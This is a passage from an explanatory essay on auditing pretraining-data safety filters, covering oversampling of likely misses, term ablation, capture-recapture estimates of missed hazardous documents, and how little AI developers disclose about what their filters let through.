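Guidance for lawyers now favours measuring recall directly. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already judged. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a manual for widely used review software, recommends a test that estimates both recall and elusion, and notes that government regulators often ask for recall.

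### Checks that find more misses with less reading

A random sample of 14,000 documents might contain only one or two targets, too few to show what is wrong with the list. Other checks can reveal the list's weak points with less reading, but none provides the same guarantee about the whole corpus.

#### Sampling the likeliest misses more heavily

Some unflagged documents are more likely than others to be targets. Under EleutherAI's two-term rule, the obvious candidates are those with exactly one listed term. Software can also find documents close in meaning to known targets, even those that share few words with them. The auditor can sample these groups more heavily and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

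Suppose 40 million unflagged documents contain exactly one listed term and 335 million contain none (both numbers are invented). The auditor reads 10,000 from each group.

| Group | Documents | Documents that each sampled one represents | Targets found | Estimated targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One listed term | 40 million | 4,000 | 15 | 60,000 |
| No listed terms | 335 million | 33,500 | 0 | 0 |

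Without the weights, the builder would estimate about 281,000 misses instead of 60,000 from the 15 targets in 20,000 documents. The builder also has 15 real examples to learn from, whereas a simple random sample of the same size would probably contain about three.

The zero in the last row is much less certain than it looks, because by the rule of three the group with no listed terms could still contain about 100,000 targets. That group would also contain the closest equivalents of silent security fixes, so an auditor who spends most of the reading time on near-misses will learn least about the documents the list is least able to catch.

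#### Hiding terms

An auditor can estimate how much a list depends on individual terms by removing some of them. Suppose the full list catches 980 of 1,000 known targets. The auditor removes a random fifth of the terms, counts the targets that the rest still catch, and repeats this many times. If the average is 975, most targets contain several listed terms, and a few gaps in the list probably matter little. If it is 850, many targets depend on one or two terms, so terms that nobody thought to list could also cause many misses.

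Gaps in a real keyword list are unlikely to be random, because someone who doesn't know a subject will miss most of its vocabulary. A useful audit would therefore also withhold a whole topic when building the list. The biology questions in the WMDP benchmark cover six topics, including virology and viral vectors. An auditor could sort the papers by topic, build a list from five, and test it on the sixth. This would be a harder test than the one EleutherAI ran.

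The auditor can also test a classifier on known hazardous documents that experts have rewritten without any of the listed terms. Its success on them gives a rough estimate of how well it would do on documents that the list misses. Developers need that estimate to decide whether to run a classifier on the whole corpus.

#### Keeping a record of dropped terms

When builders drop a term to meet a precision threshold, they can usually estimate how much recall they will lose by counting the known targets that only this term catches. They can record that number and their reason for dropping the term. Forty terms may each look dispensable if each one catches only 0.1% of known targets that no other term catches, but dropping all forty lowers recall by 4 percentage points.

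The builder has to recount after each change. Suppose two terms catch the same 50 targets, which no other term catches. The builder can drop either term without losing any targets, but then dropping the other would lose all 50.

#### Comparing two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many targets a corpus contains. If one detector finds A targets, another finds B, and both find the same C of them, then:

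estimated total = A × B / C

Data from software research can be used to test this formula against a known total. *Automated Mapping of Vulnerability Advisories onto their Fix Commits* (Hommersom, Sabetta and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 1,248 vulnerabilities whose fixes were already known. Searching commit messages for the CVE number found fixes for 152 of them (12.18%), and following links from the NVD found fixes for 143 (11.46%). Together the two methods covered 279, so both must have found fixes for the same 16. The formula gives 152 × 143 / 16, or about 1,360, which is only 9% too high even though the two methods together found less than a quarter of the fixes.

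The formula works here because the methods were nearly independent, but it underestimates the total when both detectors miss the same kind of target. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 targets, of which 400 are in a language that neither detector can handle. Each detector independently finds 80% of the other 600, or 480, with 384 in common. The formula gives a total of 480 × 480 / 384, or 600. The auditor would conclude that each detector has a recall of 80%, when it is 48%.

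A classifier trained on documents that a word list flagged is likely to miss some of the same documents the list misses, so this method would probably undercount the targets in a corpus like EleutherAI's. Treating the estimate as a minimum is safer.

Agreement among more detectors doesn't solve the problem. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), four workflows for selecting research papers all rejected the same 209 records. A later run with a newer language model kept 13 of them. The researchers reread those 13 and decided that two had deserved a closer look. They don't appear to have reread the other 196.

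### What an outside auditor would need, and what developers publish

An outside auditor would need access to the unflagged documents, or at least to a random sample that the developer couldn't influence. The auditor would also need:

- the definition of a target, with the rulings on borderline cases
- the exact list and rules, with proof that the developer fixed them before anyone drew the sample
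- the number of documents flagged and let through, broken down by language and type of document
- each reader's labels from before any discussion, and the results on planted targets
- the record of dropped terms
- the results of every earlier audit, including failures

Earlier audits matter because a developer could keep drawing samples until one contained no targets. A list with a 5% chance of passing each audit has about a 50% chance of passing at least one of 14.

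Publishing only totals makes an audit impossible to repeat. Li and colleagues released scripts that reproduce their recall calculation, but not the identities of the 600 sampled records or the individual human labels. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic but not the labelling. With hazardous text, there is a good reason to keep the missed documents private, because a list of them would be a guide to dangerous material. A trusted auditor could examine them privately and publish only the counts.

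In the patent case, a court ordered Deal Genius to disclose the sizes of the null set and the sample, and the number of relevant documents in the sample. The other side used those numbers to argue for another search. But lawyers have no agreed standard for such tests. As of January 2021, according to *Vetting and Validation of AI Enabled Tools*, no organisation certified document-review tools or the methods for checking them.

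AI developers publish much less about what their filters miss. EleutherAI is unusually open. It released its filtering code, described its prompts and thresholds, and reported how many documents each filter removed. Its pretraining corpus is a deduplicated version of DCLM, a public collection of web pages, so anyone with the full blocklist could flag the same documents and carry out the audit in this section without EleutherAI's help. But EleutherAI published no sample of unflagged documents, and no outside group appears to have labelled one.

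The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the American company Reflection published in November 2026, has one paragraph on safety filtering of the pretraining data. It gives no figures for how much text the safety filters removed, how often they were wrong, or how much unwanted text they missed.

The same report is far more detailed about filters for text quality. Reflection tested its quality classifier on a random-style sample of ordinary web pages held out of training, and on a small set of difficult pages hand-picked to expose particular weaknesses. It compared the results with those of two public classifiers, and it trained models on the text each classifier selected to see which worked best. It also reported how much text each stage of quality filtering removed. Reflection could evidently test a filter on natural web text. A similar test of a safety filter would need a clear definition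 of hazardous text and many more labels, because hazardous documents are much rarer than low-quality ones.

Most of what Reflection disclosed about hazardous knowledge comes from tests of the finished model. For example, Beam scored 52% on the text-only questions of a virology test, compared with 21.1% for human experts. Like EleutherAI's benchmark scores, such results cannot replace a sample of the text that a filter let through.
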